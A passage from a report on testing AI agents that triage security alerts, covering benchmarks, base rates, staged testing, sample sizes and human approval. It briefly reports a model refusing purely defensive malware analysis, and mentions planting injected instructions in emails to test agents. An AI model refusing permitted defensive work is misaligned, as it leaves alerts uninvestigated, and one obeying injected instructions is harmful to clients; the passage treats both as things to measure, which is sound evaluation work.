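The same design can perform much worse with a different underlying model. The researchers ran the full four-agent design on five openly available models, using the 300-alert set. Llama 3.1 8B caught 5 of the 54 attack alerts. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 but also escalated 31 harmless alerts. Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's totals, although it is much smaller than some of the models that did badly. *I2C-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar dependence in a multi-agent system that triages alerts about attacks meant to overwhelm a website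 with traffic. Without special training, a small Qwen model scored an F1 of 0.236 on 1,400 alerts, while escalating every alert would have scored 0.444. A provider that changes its model should test the system again as if it were new.

### When attacks are rare

In the main test, the four-agent design had a precision of nearly 95%, which would fall sharply in a queue with fewer attacks. If *p* is the share of alerts that come from attacks, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless alerts that the system escalates, then precision is

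*rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The test gives *r* = 218/225, or 96.9%, and *f* = 12/1,022, or about 1.2%. The table applies these rates and Direct-Prompt's to a million alerts.

| System and attack rate | Attack alerts caught | Attack alerts missed | False escalations | Share of escalations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-agent design, 1 in 1,000 | 969 | 31 | about 11,700 | 8% |
| Direct-Prompt, 1 in 1,000 | 596 | 404 | about 980 | 38% |
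| Four-agent design, 1 in 10,000 | 97 | 3 | about 11,700 | 0.8% |

If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, the four-agent design catches 373 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt but makes about 10,700 more false escalations, or 29 for each extra attack alert. If each false escalation takes ten minutes to review, an analyst would spend nearly five hours on those 29. That work is worthwhile if the extra alert reveals an intruder in a mailbox, but not if it reveals another scan of a public website.

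These projections rest on very few mistakes. The four-agent design wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.7% and 2.0%, or 6,700 to 20,400 false escalations. Direct-Prompt's rate is even less certain because it comes from a single error. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, the four-agent design would have to escalate fewer than 0.1% of harmless alerts, about a twelfth of its measured rate, for half of its escalations to be real. A test with 1,022 harmless alerts is too small to confirm a rate that low.

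Stefan Axelsson made the underlying argument about intrusion detectors in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that the field still doesn't clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

The right value of *p* also depends on what counts as an attack. The rate of one in 10,000 comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. That rate includes only alerts from attacks that succeeded. At least another 27% of the alerts came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. ALERT-BENCH counts scans as attacks because they belonged to a campaign that went further, but an agent often can't tell from a scan whether the intruder will get in. If it escalated most failed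 attempts at a centre like this one, analysts would receive hundreds of thousands of alerts per million, not 11,700. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the study also didn't appear in the network alerts, so no triage of those alerts could have caught them.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) used a simulation of a large technology company's network to measure how many attacks, rather than individual alerts, were lost in triage by a language model. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks, so analysts saw no trace of them. Canale then added fixed rules that sent alerts with a high risk score straight to analysts and let the model close other alerts only if its confidence was at least 0.9.

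With those rules, 80% of the attacks that the system detected reached an analyst regardless of the model's verdict. The model decided the other 25 attacks across three simulated networks and missed none of them, though it missed four on three new networks. This is a simulation by a single researcher, but it suggests a practical way to limit the damage from bad verdicts, provided the risk scores are reliable. The whole system found 61% of attacks on the first three networks but only 17% of attacks of kinds that Canale had excluded from its tuning.

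## What to test before agents serve clients

The attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH all came from one campaign, so it can't measure how well a provider's agents would protect the accountant's firm. Other public benchmarks cover other parts of the job, but they mostly test a language model with a few search tools rather than a finished service. The provider has to test what these benchmarks leave out itself, before its agents can close an alert or lock an account.

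### What public benchmarks measure

Some of the work is reading technical evidence that someone else has collected. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 609 questions about malicious programs and 588 about threat-intelligence reports. For the malware questions, the model gets a log of what the program did on an isolated test computer. The questions are multiple choice, and a model scores only if it picks every correct option and no others. Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek answered 23–34% of the malware questions correctly, and 43–53% of the report questions when given the reports as images. Random guessing would score below 2% on either set.

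Deason and colleagues, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, hadn't yet tested GPT-5 or Claude 4, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. The test also omits most of what a security agent does, because the model never searches for evidence, closes an alert or contains an attack. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* objects that the test turns defenders' tasks into exams. The researchers warn against using the scores to predict performance in production, and expect organisations to want their own test sets.

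*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to find the evidence. Microsoft staff and academic researchers simulated eight attacks on a fictional ski company and collected the logs in 57 tables. Each of the 589 questions starts from one alert and asks for a fact that the agent can reach only by following a trail, such as from a user to an email to another account. A correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer that contains an intermediate finding gets 0.4 for the last step before the answer and less for earlier steps.

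Of the 19 models in the published results, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4.1, the model behind the main ALERT-BENCH results, scored 0.338. The scores include partial credit, so 0.606 isn't the share of questions Opus answered correctly. Its scores ranged from 0.491 on one intrusion to 0.825 on an email fraud and account takeover much like the accountant's case. Every question presupposes an attack, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would recognise a harmless login.

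The agents in *ExCyTIn-Bench* also benefit from alerts that detection rules had already raised. When the researchers removed the alert tables, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests hunting without such alerts. An agent gets between 75,000 and 135,000 Windows log records and has to flag the time of every malicious event. To pass, it must find at least half of the malicious events in each tactic (a stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords or moving to another computer).

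None of the five models passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it flagged only 3.8% of malicious events on average and reached the 50% mark on 5 of 13 tactics. The other four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not reach it on any tactic.

The score of 3.8% may understate how well the models would do in practice. An intrusion can leave hundreds of malicious events, and finding a few may be enough for an analyst to discover the rest. The answer key also comes from detection rules, so a SIEM running the same rules should find many of the events without an agent. The pass mark is more informative, because an agent that finds nothing in one stage of an attack could miss an intruder active only in that stage.

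A larger run in April 2026 tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, and again none passed. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* reports that Opus 4.6 still did best, with an average "success" of 46%, but also quotes a top score of 4.49%. The higher figure may count the kinds of attack found, and the lower one individual events. Kumar runs Simbian, which sells an autonomous SOC platform and argues that models need extra software around them, so the company benefits when models fail without it. Newer models may do better.

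### What an investigation costs

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested newer models on a public competition by Splunk, a maker of SIEM software. Agents searched logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Each model tried every question three times, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. The researchers also asked the models the same questions without any logs or tools.

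| Model | Share of points | Cost per 1,000 points | Tool calls | Share of points without logs or tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | $2.98 | 603 | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | $3.55 | 1,567 | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | $4.70 | 1,357 | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | $3.52 | 309 | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | $6.76 | 1,481 | 54.9% |

The best model also cost the least per point. A bigger budget helped little; doubling the limit for DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The costs include the model and paid look-ups but not the SIEM or the analyst who reviews the answer, which may well cost a provider more.

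The last column shows that three models earned about half the points without seeing any log entries, probably because their training data included the competition's answers. A provider that chose a model by its score on a public test like this one could be choosing one that had memorized the answers, so testing on the provider's own unpublished cases is safer.

Fable's safety filters also interrupted 5 of its 93 attempts, although the task was purely defensive. A provider should count such refusals in its own tests, because an agent that refuses to examine malicious code overnight leaves the alert uninvestigated.

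### What outsiders have tested

The performance figures that Critical Start, Blackpoint Cyber, Pondurance and CyberProof advertise for their agents come from the companies themselves. Independent tests do exist for endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which watch individual computers and can block programs on them. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites one that tried four attack scenarios on 11 commercial products. Most of the products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks. The paper also cites the research organisation MITRE's public evaluations, which don't disclose the settings that vendors change to improve their scores.

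These tests can show whether a product would record an attack on the accountant's laptop, but not whether a provider's agents would then close the alert. A client that wants outside evidence about the agents should ask who ran the test and whether the tested service had the same settings the client will get.

### Four stages of testing

A provider can test its agents in four stages, each of which exposes faults that the earlier ones can't.

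| Stage | What it can reveal | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Wrong verdicts on cases with known answers | A serious attack closed as harmless, or a miss rate above the agreed limit |
| Planted attacks | Missing logs, attacks that raise no alert, obedience to an attacker's instructions | Any access to another client's data, or a missed attack that the service promises to catch |
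| Silent running beside analysts | Workload, delays and local habits that look like attacks | More escalations than analysts can review, or a proposed action that would have caused serious disruption |
| Limited action | Incomplete containment and failures to restore access | An action on the wrong client or account, or one that staff can't reverse |

In a replay, the agents must see only what existed at the time. If the São Paulo address went on a list of hostile addresses the day after the break-in, an agent that consults today's list gets a large hint. The analyst's closing note would give away the answer. The cases should also be newer than the ones engineers used to write the agents' instructions. Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting cases by date, for example using the oldest 70% for development and the newest 30% for the test.

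Past verdicts can be wrong. If an analyst dismissed a real attack last year, the replay would count the agent's correct escalation as a false alarm. A senior analyst should re-examine every case where the agent disagrees with the old verdict, plus a random sample of cases where they agree.

In the next stage, testers carry out harmless versions of real attacks. For example, a tester might log in to a test account at the accountant's firm from abroad and set up a rule that forwards invoices. This also checks whether the logs arrive and the detection rule fires, which a replay does not test. Testers should also hide instructions in emails and file names, and try to make the agent fetch another client's records.

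The client's other security software can distort this test's results. Prinos and Brush, who work for Horizon3.ai, used its automated attack tool against a laboratory network protected by Microsoft Defender. In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs led Defender to treat the computers as high-risk. It then locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacks before they produced any records, so several consecutive runs yielded almost no data. A tester could have mistakenly attributed Defender's actions to the agent under test. Testers need to clear old alerts between runs and record which component took each action.

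During silent running, the agents investigate live alerts and record their verdicts and proposed actions, but nothing reaches the client's systems. Human analysts handle the same alerts without seeing the agents' verdicts, which might influence their judgment. Microsoft recommends something similar for Defender's policies, according to Prinos and Brush. Administrators log for 30 days what a new policy would have blocked, then add exceptions for legitimate software before letting the policy block anything. Thirty days may be too short for an accountancy firm, because a trial in June would miss the unusual activity before a January tax deadline.

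Silent running measures workload much better than it measures missed attacks. Suppose 30 clients take part for 30 days and each gets 100 alerts a day. If one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, only nine of the 90,000 alerts will be from attacks, which is too few to measure closely how often the agent misses one. An agent that escalates 1.2% of harmless alerts would produce more than 1,000 false escalations, enough to measure that rate closely.

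In the last stage, the agents can take actions that are easy to reverse, such as ending sessions, at a few clients that have agreed to the trial. Analysts should be on duty, and ordinary software should limit the number of actions per hour. The provider also has to check that the agents finish the job. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark in which agents clean up a compromised computer, found that the agents tend to apply the obvious first fix but rarely complete the rest. If an agent reset the accountant's password but left the forwarding rule in place, her invoices would keep going to the intruder.

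### Why one run per case is not enough

Because an agent can reach different verdicts on the same alert, the provider should run each test case many times. Suppose an agent escalates the accountant's alert nine times out of ten and wrongly closes it the other time. A single run has a 90% chance of missing the error, while 20 runs have an 88% chance of catching it at least once.

Repeated runs also show what kind of fix would help. Two agents might each miss 5% of attacks on average, but one misses any given attack in about 5% of its runs, while the other always misses the same five attacks out of 100. If the provider runs each alert twice and escalates it when either run does, the first agent's miss rate falls to about 0.25%, provided its runs err independently, but false escalations could as much as double. The second agent still misses the same five attacks, so it needs better instructions,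 tools or evidence.

The computing for repeated test runs is cheap. The four-agent triage design cost 11 cents per alert, and at that rate, running 300 cases 20 times each would cost about $650. But repeated runs can't replace different cases, because an agent that handles 30 attacks correctly ten times each has still faced only 30 attacks.

### Testing the agents as a team

Tests of single agents help engineers locate a fault, but they can miss mistakes that happen when one agent hands work to another. For example, a search for the accountant's recent logins might time out, and the agent that requested it might report "no suspicious logins found" to the agent that gives the verdict. Both agents could have passed separate tests in which every search worked.

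Even without such faults, agents that score well separately can do worse as a team. If three agents work in sequence, each gets 98% of its cases right, and any mistake makes the final verdict wrong, the team gets about 94% right when their errors are independent. The team could do better than that if later agents correct earlier ones, so the provider has to run the whole team to find out how accurate it is.

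Testers should cause faults on purpose, such as making a search fail or giving one agent a false note from another, and then check the final verdict. They should also send a burst of alerts from many clients, since delays may appear only under load. A timeout should count as a failure even if another company caused it. Kassianik and colleagues counted failed calls to one model's provider this way, so that their score reflected the system a user would get.

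A model's score alone doesn't show how well a product built on it will perform. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) found that models did better when they followed a standard sequence of steps than when they reasoned freely. A provider's instructions and tools can therefore make the same model perform better or worse.

### How many attacks a test needs

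Suppose a provider wants to show that its agents miss fewer than 1% of attacks. If they miss a share *m* and the attacks in the test are independent, the chance that they catch all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a system that misses 1% must have at most a 5% chance of passing without a miss:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 attacks with no misses, or 473 if the provider allows one. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 attacks with no misses.

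These have to be separate attacks rather than alerts, so Tsegai and colleagues' 225 attack alerts would count for little more than one case.

Results from small tests can look much stronger than they are. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect recall for a triage agent on six synthetic alerts. The rule-based system in the same comparison had a recall of 0.75, so four of the six alerts must have been attacks. Catching all four is consistent with missing up to 53% of attacks.

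A small client can't do much better with its own data. If it gets 100 alerts a day and one in 10,000 comes from an attack, it will get three or four attack alerts a year and need about 82 years to collect 299.

A test with 299 attacks also often fails good agents. An agent that misses only 0.5% of attacks has a 22% chance of finishing the test without a miss, so a provider that can find more cases should use a larger test and allow a few misses.

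When an agent fails, the provider may be tempted to keep adjusting and retesting it until it passes. If each new version still misses 1% of attacks, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten versions will pass, even if each is tested on fresh cases. Reusing the same cases is worse, because engineers can fix those mistakes without improving anything else. The provider should set the pass mark in advance, keep the final test cases away from the people who write the agents' instructions, and report how many versions failed.

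### Why pooled results can mislead

Pooling clients' alerts gives the provider a workable number of attacks to test with. A thousand clients with 100 alerts a day would together have about ten attack alerts a day, or roughly 300 a month. But the provider can use only the attacks that somebody recognised, so the pool probably contains too many obvious ones. Planted attacks help correct this.

A pooled result can also hide poor performance for one group of clients. In this invented test, the last column gives the highest miss rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

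| Type of client | Attacks | Missed | Miss rate | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices using standard cloud software | 1,700 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Shops with payment terminals | 250 | 0 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Factories with industrial control systems | 50 | 8 | 16% | 27% |
| All clients | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The provider could truthfully advertise 95% confidence that its agents miss fewer than 1% of attacks across this mix of clients. But if a factory bought the service on that basis, the agents would close about one in six attacks on it as harmless. The agents missed none of the 250 attacks on the shops, but that is too few attacks to show that the miss rate for shops is below 1%.

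The provider should therefore set a pass mark for each type of client. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* similarly argues that banks, healthcare providers and operators of critical infrastructure face different threats and need different tests. The types should reflect the evidence an agent will see and the attacks it is likely to face, and industry is only a rough guide to these. An accountancy firm and a law firm with the same email system and logs may belong to the same type, while two factories with different control equipment may need separate pass marks.

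Testing ten types to the 1% standard would take 2,990 attacks, and the provider may not have enough for the rarer types. A statistical model can use data from similar types, but this means assuming the similarity that the test was supposed to check. Where planted attacks can't make up the shortfall either, the agents should only gather evidence and recommend a verdict, and people should close the alerts.

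Each new client should still get a small test. Five planted attacks can expose a serious local fault, though they are too few to establish a low miss rate. If a missing log feed made the agents overlook half of all attacks at one client, they would have a 97% chance of missing at least one of five independent attacks, which would reveal the fault.

### Which changes call for a new test

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and clients. Changing any of these can make the result out of date.

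| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version, or new settings for the current one | The whole sequence |
| Instructions | A different rule for when an empty search justifies closing an alert | Replay with repeated runs, then planted attacks and a short silent run |
| Tool or data source | The SIEM renames the field that holds a login's location | Tests of that tool, then a replay with the whole team |
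| Kind of client | The provider's first hospital | Planted attacks, silent running and limited action at that kind of client |
| Authority | Permission to isolate servers as well as end sessions | Silent running and limited action for the new power |

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Kassianik and colleagues ran the Splunk test twice on each of three GPT-5.6 models. Sol's score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, Terra's from 92.1% to 77.9% and Luna's from 83.7% to 71.2%. OpenAI had verified the researchers' account between the runs, but OpenAI's systems may also have changed, so the cause is unknown. Prinos and Brush likewise found that Defender's automatic behaviour varied during their evaluation. Providers therefore can't rely only on suppliers' version numbers to decide when to retest, and have to keep rerunning known cases after release.

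Before making a planned change, the provider should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case. Both might catch 297 of 300 attacks, yet the new version might miss three that the old one caught. If all three involve stolen sessions, the update would make the system worse at catching that kind of attack for every client, even though the overall score stayed the same. The provider should make the same comparison when an agent proposes the change, as when Critical Start's AI Engineering Agent proposes changes to other agents' instructions.

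## When a person must approve, and whether approval works

A provider cannot tell which actions should wait for a person's approval just by measuring how often its agents err. Some commercial services propose a containment action and wait for approval, while others lock the account before anyone approves. Requiring approval every time protects the client only if the person approving can spot a bad request and does so before the intruder has finished.

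### Five levels of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. The last column applies the paper's levels to the accountant's stolen login.

| Level | Division of work | The accountant's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything by hand | An analyst finds the São Paulo login and disables the account |
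| 1 | AI ranks alerts and recommends actions | The AI suggests disabling the account, and an analyst decides and does it |
| 2 | AI prepares the response, and an analyst approves critical steps | The agent has the command ready and waits for a yes |
| 3 | AI carries out defined actions alone and refers unusual cases to analysts | The agent disables the account, and an analyst reviews this later |
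| 4 | AI handles the whole incident, and people set policy and audit | The agent disables the account and later restores it, and nobody looks unless an audit picks the case |

Pre-authorised containment is usually level 3, because a person checks it only afterwards. One service can work at several levels. Critical Start's analysts approve containment, which is level 2, but its registry closes alerts without anyone reading them.

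Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula for how much autonomy a task should have:

*A* = 1 − (*λ*₁*C* + *λ*₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *A* is autonomy, *C* is the task's complexity, *R* is its risk and *T* is the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the two *λ*s are weights. The formula describes tendencies reasonably well, but a provider shouldn't use it to set permissions. If trust reaches 1, autonomy is 1 however large the risk, so a fully trusted agent could shut down a hospital's servers without approval. The formula also leaves out the harm caused by waiting for approval, which is the main reason to let an agent act alone.

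### Who can say yes

The provider's analyst has seen similar break-ins at other clients, can read the evidence, and is awake at three in the morning. But the analyst probably doesn't know whether the accountant is in Brazil, or that her clients' tax returns are due tomorrow. Her firm's IT staff can find out both, though they may be asleep and may not recognise a malicious forwarding rule. The accountant could settle the question herself if the provider contacted her by phoning a number it already held, rather than by email, which the intruder would also receive.

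It makes sense for the analyst to judge how likely an attack is and for the client to judge how much harm a disruption would do. The client can make that judgment in advance. For example, it might let the provider disable any employee's account at any hour, except the accounts of the two people who run payroll during the last week of the month.

People find it hard to commit to standing permission rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action individually. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this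 group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided case by case. When a prompt for an unrequested action appeared, people with standing rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for those who decided case by case.

The participants weren't security staff, and Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group separately instead of assigning them at random. Some of the unrequested actions were ones many people would welcome, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. The preference for "ask" should still concern providers, because a client that chooses "ask me" for every containment action has pre-authorised none of them and needs someone to answer the phone at night.

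### A threshold for acting without waiting

Suppose the agent gives the São Paulo login a probability *p* of being an attack. If the login is an attack and the agent waits for approval, the firm suffers an extra loss *L* from what the intruder does in the meantime. If the login is harmless and the agent acts at once, the firm bears the cost *D* of a needless disruption. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of *pL*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. The agent should act without waiting when

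*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently *p* > *D*/(*L* + *D*)

This assumes that the person who eventually answers is always right.

Suppose *L* is 100. In a quiet week, the harm from locking the accountant out might be 1, which puts the threshold at 1/101, or about 1%. On the day the tax returns are due, the harm might be 50, which raises the threshold to 50/150, or about 33%. An agent that estimates a 10% chance of an attack should therefore lock the account in the quiet week but wait on the deadline day. A single threshold can't be right for both days, or for thousands of different clients.

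Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a threshold of the same form to decide whether to escalate an alert. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, their threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. They first calibrate the model's scores, so that about 30% of the alerts scored 0.3 really are attacks. The threshold means little without this step. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, for example, one agent was 95% confident in a false alarm. Calibration is also hard to check at low scores, where it matters most, because 1,000 alerts correctly scored at 1% would contain only about ten attacks.

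Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that escalates alerts scored between 0.45 and 0.55 even when they fall below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.09, every alert in that range is already above it, so the rule has no effect. A provider that wants people to review doubtful cases should choose those scored near its own threshold rather than near 0.5.

### Actions that someone can undo

The cost of a wrong disruption depends on how soon someone reverses it. If the disruption costs the client *c* an hour for *t* hours and does lasting damage *F*, its total cost is *D* = *ct* + *F*.

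Suppose the accountant is working through the night before a deadline and a lockout costs her firm 2 an hour, with no lasting damage. If an analyst reviews every suspension within 15 minutes, *D* is 0.5 and the threshold is about 0.5%. If she stays locked out for 15 hours, until the IT staff arrive and fix it, *D* is 30 and the threshold is 23%. A provider that reviews its agents' actions quickly can therefore let them act on weaker evidence. Quick review barely lowers the threshold for an action such as wiping a computer without a backup, because nearly all the cost is in *F*.

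A milder action may also be available. Suppose that suspending the account would prevent the whole loss of 100 if the agent is right but cause a loss of 50 if it is wrong, while ending the sessions and demanding a second proof of identity would prevent 60 but cause a loss of only 1. The milder action is worth taking if the probability that the agent is right is above 1/61, or less than 2%. Suspension is better only above 49/89, or about 55%, because it prevents 40 more if the agent is right but causes 49 more in losses if it is wrong. Without the milder option, the agent would have suspended the account at any probability above 33%.

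Ordinary software can enforce rules about which actions need a person's approval. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and by how much damage they could do. It blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, lets through anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. A client might forbid wiping computers, allow the provider to end an ordinary employee's sessions, and ask to be called about everything else. The categories need to be fine enough that people don't get requests about harmless actions, but not so fine that the lists become a burden to maintain.

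### How 167 analysts handled an agent's mistakes

An approval step depends on the approver's ability to catch mistakes, which Microsoft has tested in professional analysts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Microsoft's James Bono (2025) ran an experiment on the company's own phishing triage agent. He had 167 outside analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, marking each one as malicious or not. The analysts could open screenshots, links and attachments that Microsoft had made safe.

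Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups. The 52 in the control group got the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. For another 59, the emails that the agent had judged malicious came first, but the analysts didn't know the reason for the order. The remaining 56 got the emails in that same order, along with the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

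The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's 25 emails included one phishing email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Each false verdict came with a plausible explanation, which only the group that saw the verdicts could read.

| Email and agent's verdict | Right answers, verdict shown | Right answers, control group |
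|---|---|---|
| Phishing, wrongly "not malicious" | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless, wrongly "malicious" | 46% | 52% |
| Phishing, rightly "malicious" | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, rightly "not malicious" | 86% | 65% |

A false "not malicious" verdict raised the share of analysts who missed the phishing email from 17% to 46%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. About half of the analysts got those emails wrong with or without the verdict, presumably because the emails looked suspicious. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, but each analyst saw only one such email, and the result is consistent with an effect of up to about 25 percentage points.

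The analysts may have been sensible to accept "not malicious" verdicts after a quick look. They earned four points for recognising a phishing email and one for recognising a harmless email, so calling an email malicious paid off only if the chance of phishing was above 20%. They knew that only 5% of the "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, so an analyst who glanced at such an email and saw nothing odd was right to agree. Pay also depended on speed, as it effectively does in a busy security operations centre.

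Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts took 50.5 seconds per email and the control group took 56.9, a difference that could easily be chance. Bono calculated the paper's headline gain, 6.5 times as many phishing emails found per minute, by leaving out the time analysts had spent on emails the agent judged harmless, because Microsoft's product closes those emails without showing them to anyone. The figure assumes that the agent is never wrong and that about 12% of emails in the queue are malicious. If the agent has 80% precision and recall, close to Microsoft's internal measurements, and 20% of emails are malicious, the gain is 3.1 times. In both cases, 83% of the gain comes from skipping emails and the rest from seeing the verdicts and explanations.

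The accuracy figures come from the same calculation. F1, the score that combines precision and recall, was 0.53 for the control group, 0.93 with a perfect agent and 0.77 with the 80% agent. Most of the improvement came from higher precision. Recall was 0.70 with the 80% agent, compared with 0.79 for the control group. After adjusting for experience, the estimated loss was four points, which could be chance. Bono infers that the added speed doesn't reduce protection, but the study's question was whether recall would stay within a band such as three points either way, and an uncertain estimate of a four-point loss can't establish that.

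Bono also argues that analysts needn't look at emails the agent has called harmless, since they will mostly agree with it. Yet the analysts who saw the false verdicts still caught 54% of those phishing emails, all of which would be missed if nobody checked. Suppose employees report 10,000 emails, of which 1,200 are phishing, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It closes 8,800 emails, 240 of them phishing. At 50 seconds each, analysts would need about 122 hours to check them all, and at the trial's rates they would find about 130 of the 240, or roughly one an hour. They would also wrongly flag about 1,200 harmless emails. These checks might be worth paying for at a bank but probably not at a small accountancy firm.

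### Over-reliance and approval fatigue

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. One of its examples is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked ten emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures were labeled as AI output, but the researchers had chosen them and made some wrong.

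The researchers required a random half of the participants to enter the right number whenever they rejected a figure. These participants let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, although this comparison covers only those who had answered an earlier survey.

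For a provider, the extra work required to refuse an action matters most. If analysts can approve a containment with one click but must write a justification to refuse it, they will probably approve more containments, including some they should refuse.

The participants were online workers with no stake in the figures. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. But Bono's experiment is some evidence that the bias can still be strong in those conditions, since professional analysts doing familiar work missed far more phishing emails after a false verdict. These weren't their own employers' emails, though, and missing one did no harm.

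Repeated requests also make human approval less reliable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point where "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Claude Code is an agent that writes software and, in its manual mode, asks permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each reviewed a series of these requests, including one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

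Anthropic published these figures to explain why the automated check would replace manual approval as the default, so it had a reason to want this result. The testers faced no consequences for mistakes in the test environment, and the company doesn't report how many safe commands its check would have blocked in the same sessions. Even so, a catch rate of one in seven for a "clearly dangerous" command is very low. A provider could use a similar check on its agents' containments, though any kind of error the check missed would affect every client.

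Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run commands, but this is weak evidence about whether approval works, since most commands are harmless. Their rejection of 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval is better evidence, though they may reject a plan as a matter of taste. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The reports can't show how often approval works, because users don't report mistakes they prevented.

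*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If analysts approved 97% of an agent's containments over a year, the provider should check how many of those approvals were right before using that rate as a reason to let the agent act without approval.

### 212 hours of review a day

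Suppose a provider gets 100,000 alerts a day. If one in 1,000 comes from an attack, the four-agent triage design would escalate about 1,270 alerts a day (1.27%). At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 212 hours a day, enough work for 37 full-time analysts, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. Reviewing every alert would take nearly 16,700 hours a day.

The work would also be monotonous, because only about 97 of the 1,270 escalated alerts would come from attacks. An analyst who reviewed 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift would see about four real attacks and 44 false alarms, and could dismiss every alert and still be right more than nine times out of ten. Anthropic's testers stopped reading under these conditions.

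### Improving the odds of a useful answer

To reduce fatigue, the approval gate keeps low-risk, reversible actions out of the queue. But a shorter queue doesn't guarantee closer attention to what remains, because in Yan's experiment the people with fewer prompts approved more of the unrequested actions. The provider also has to give the approver useful information about each action.

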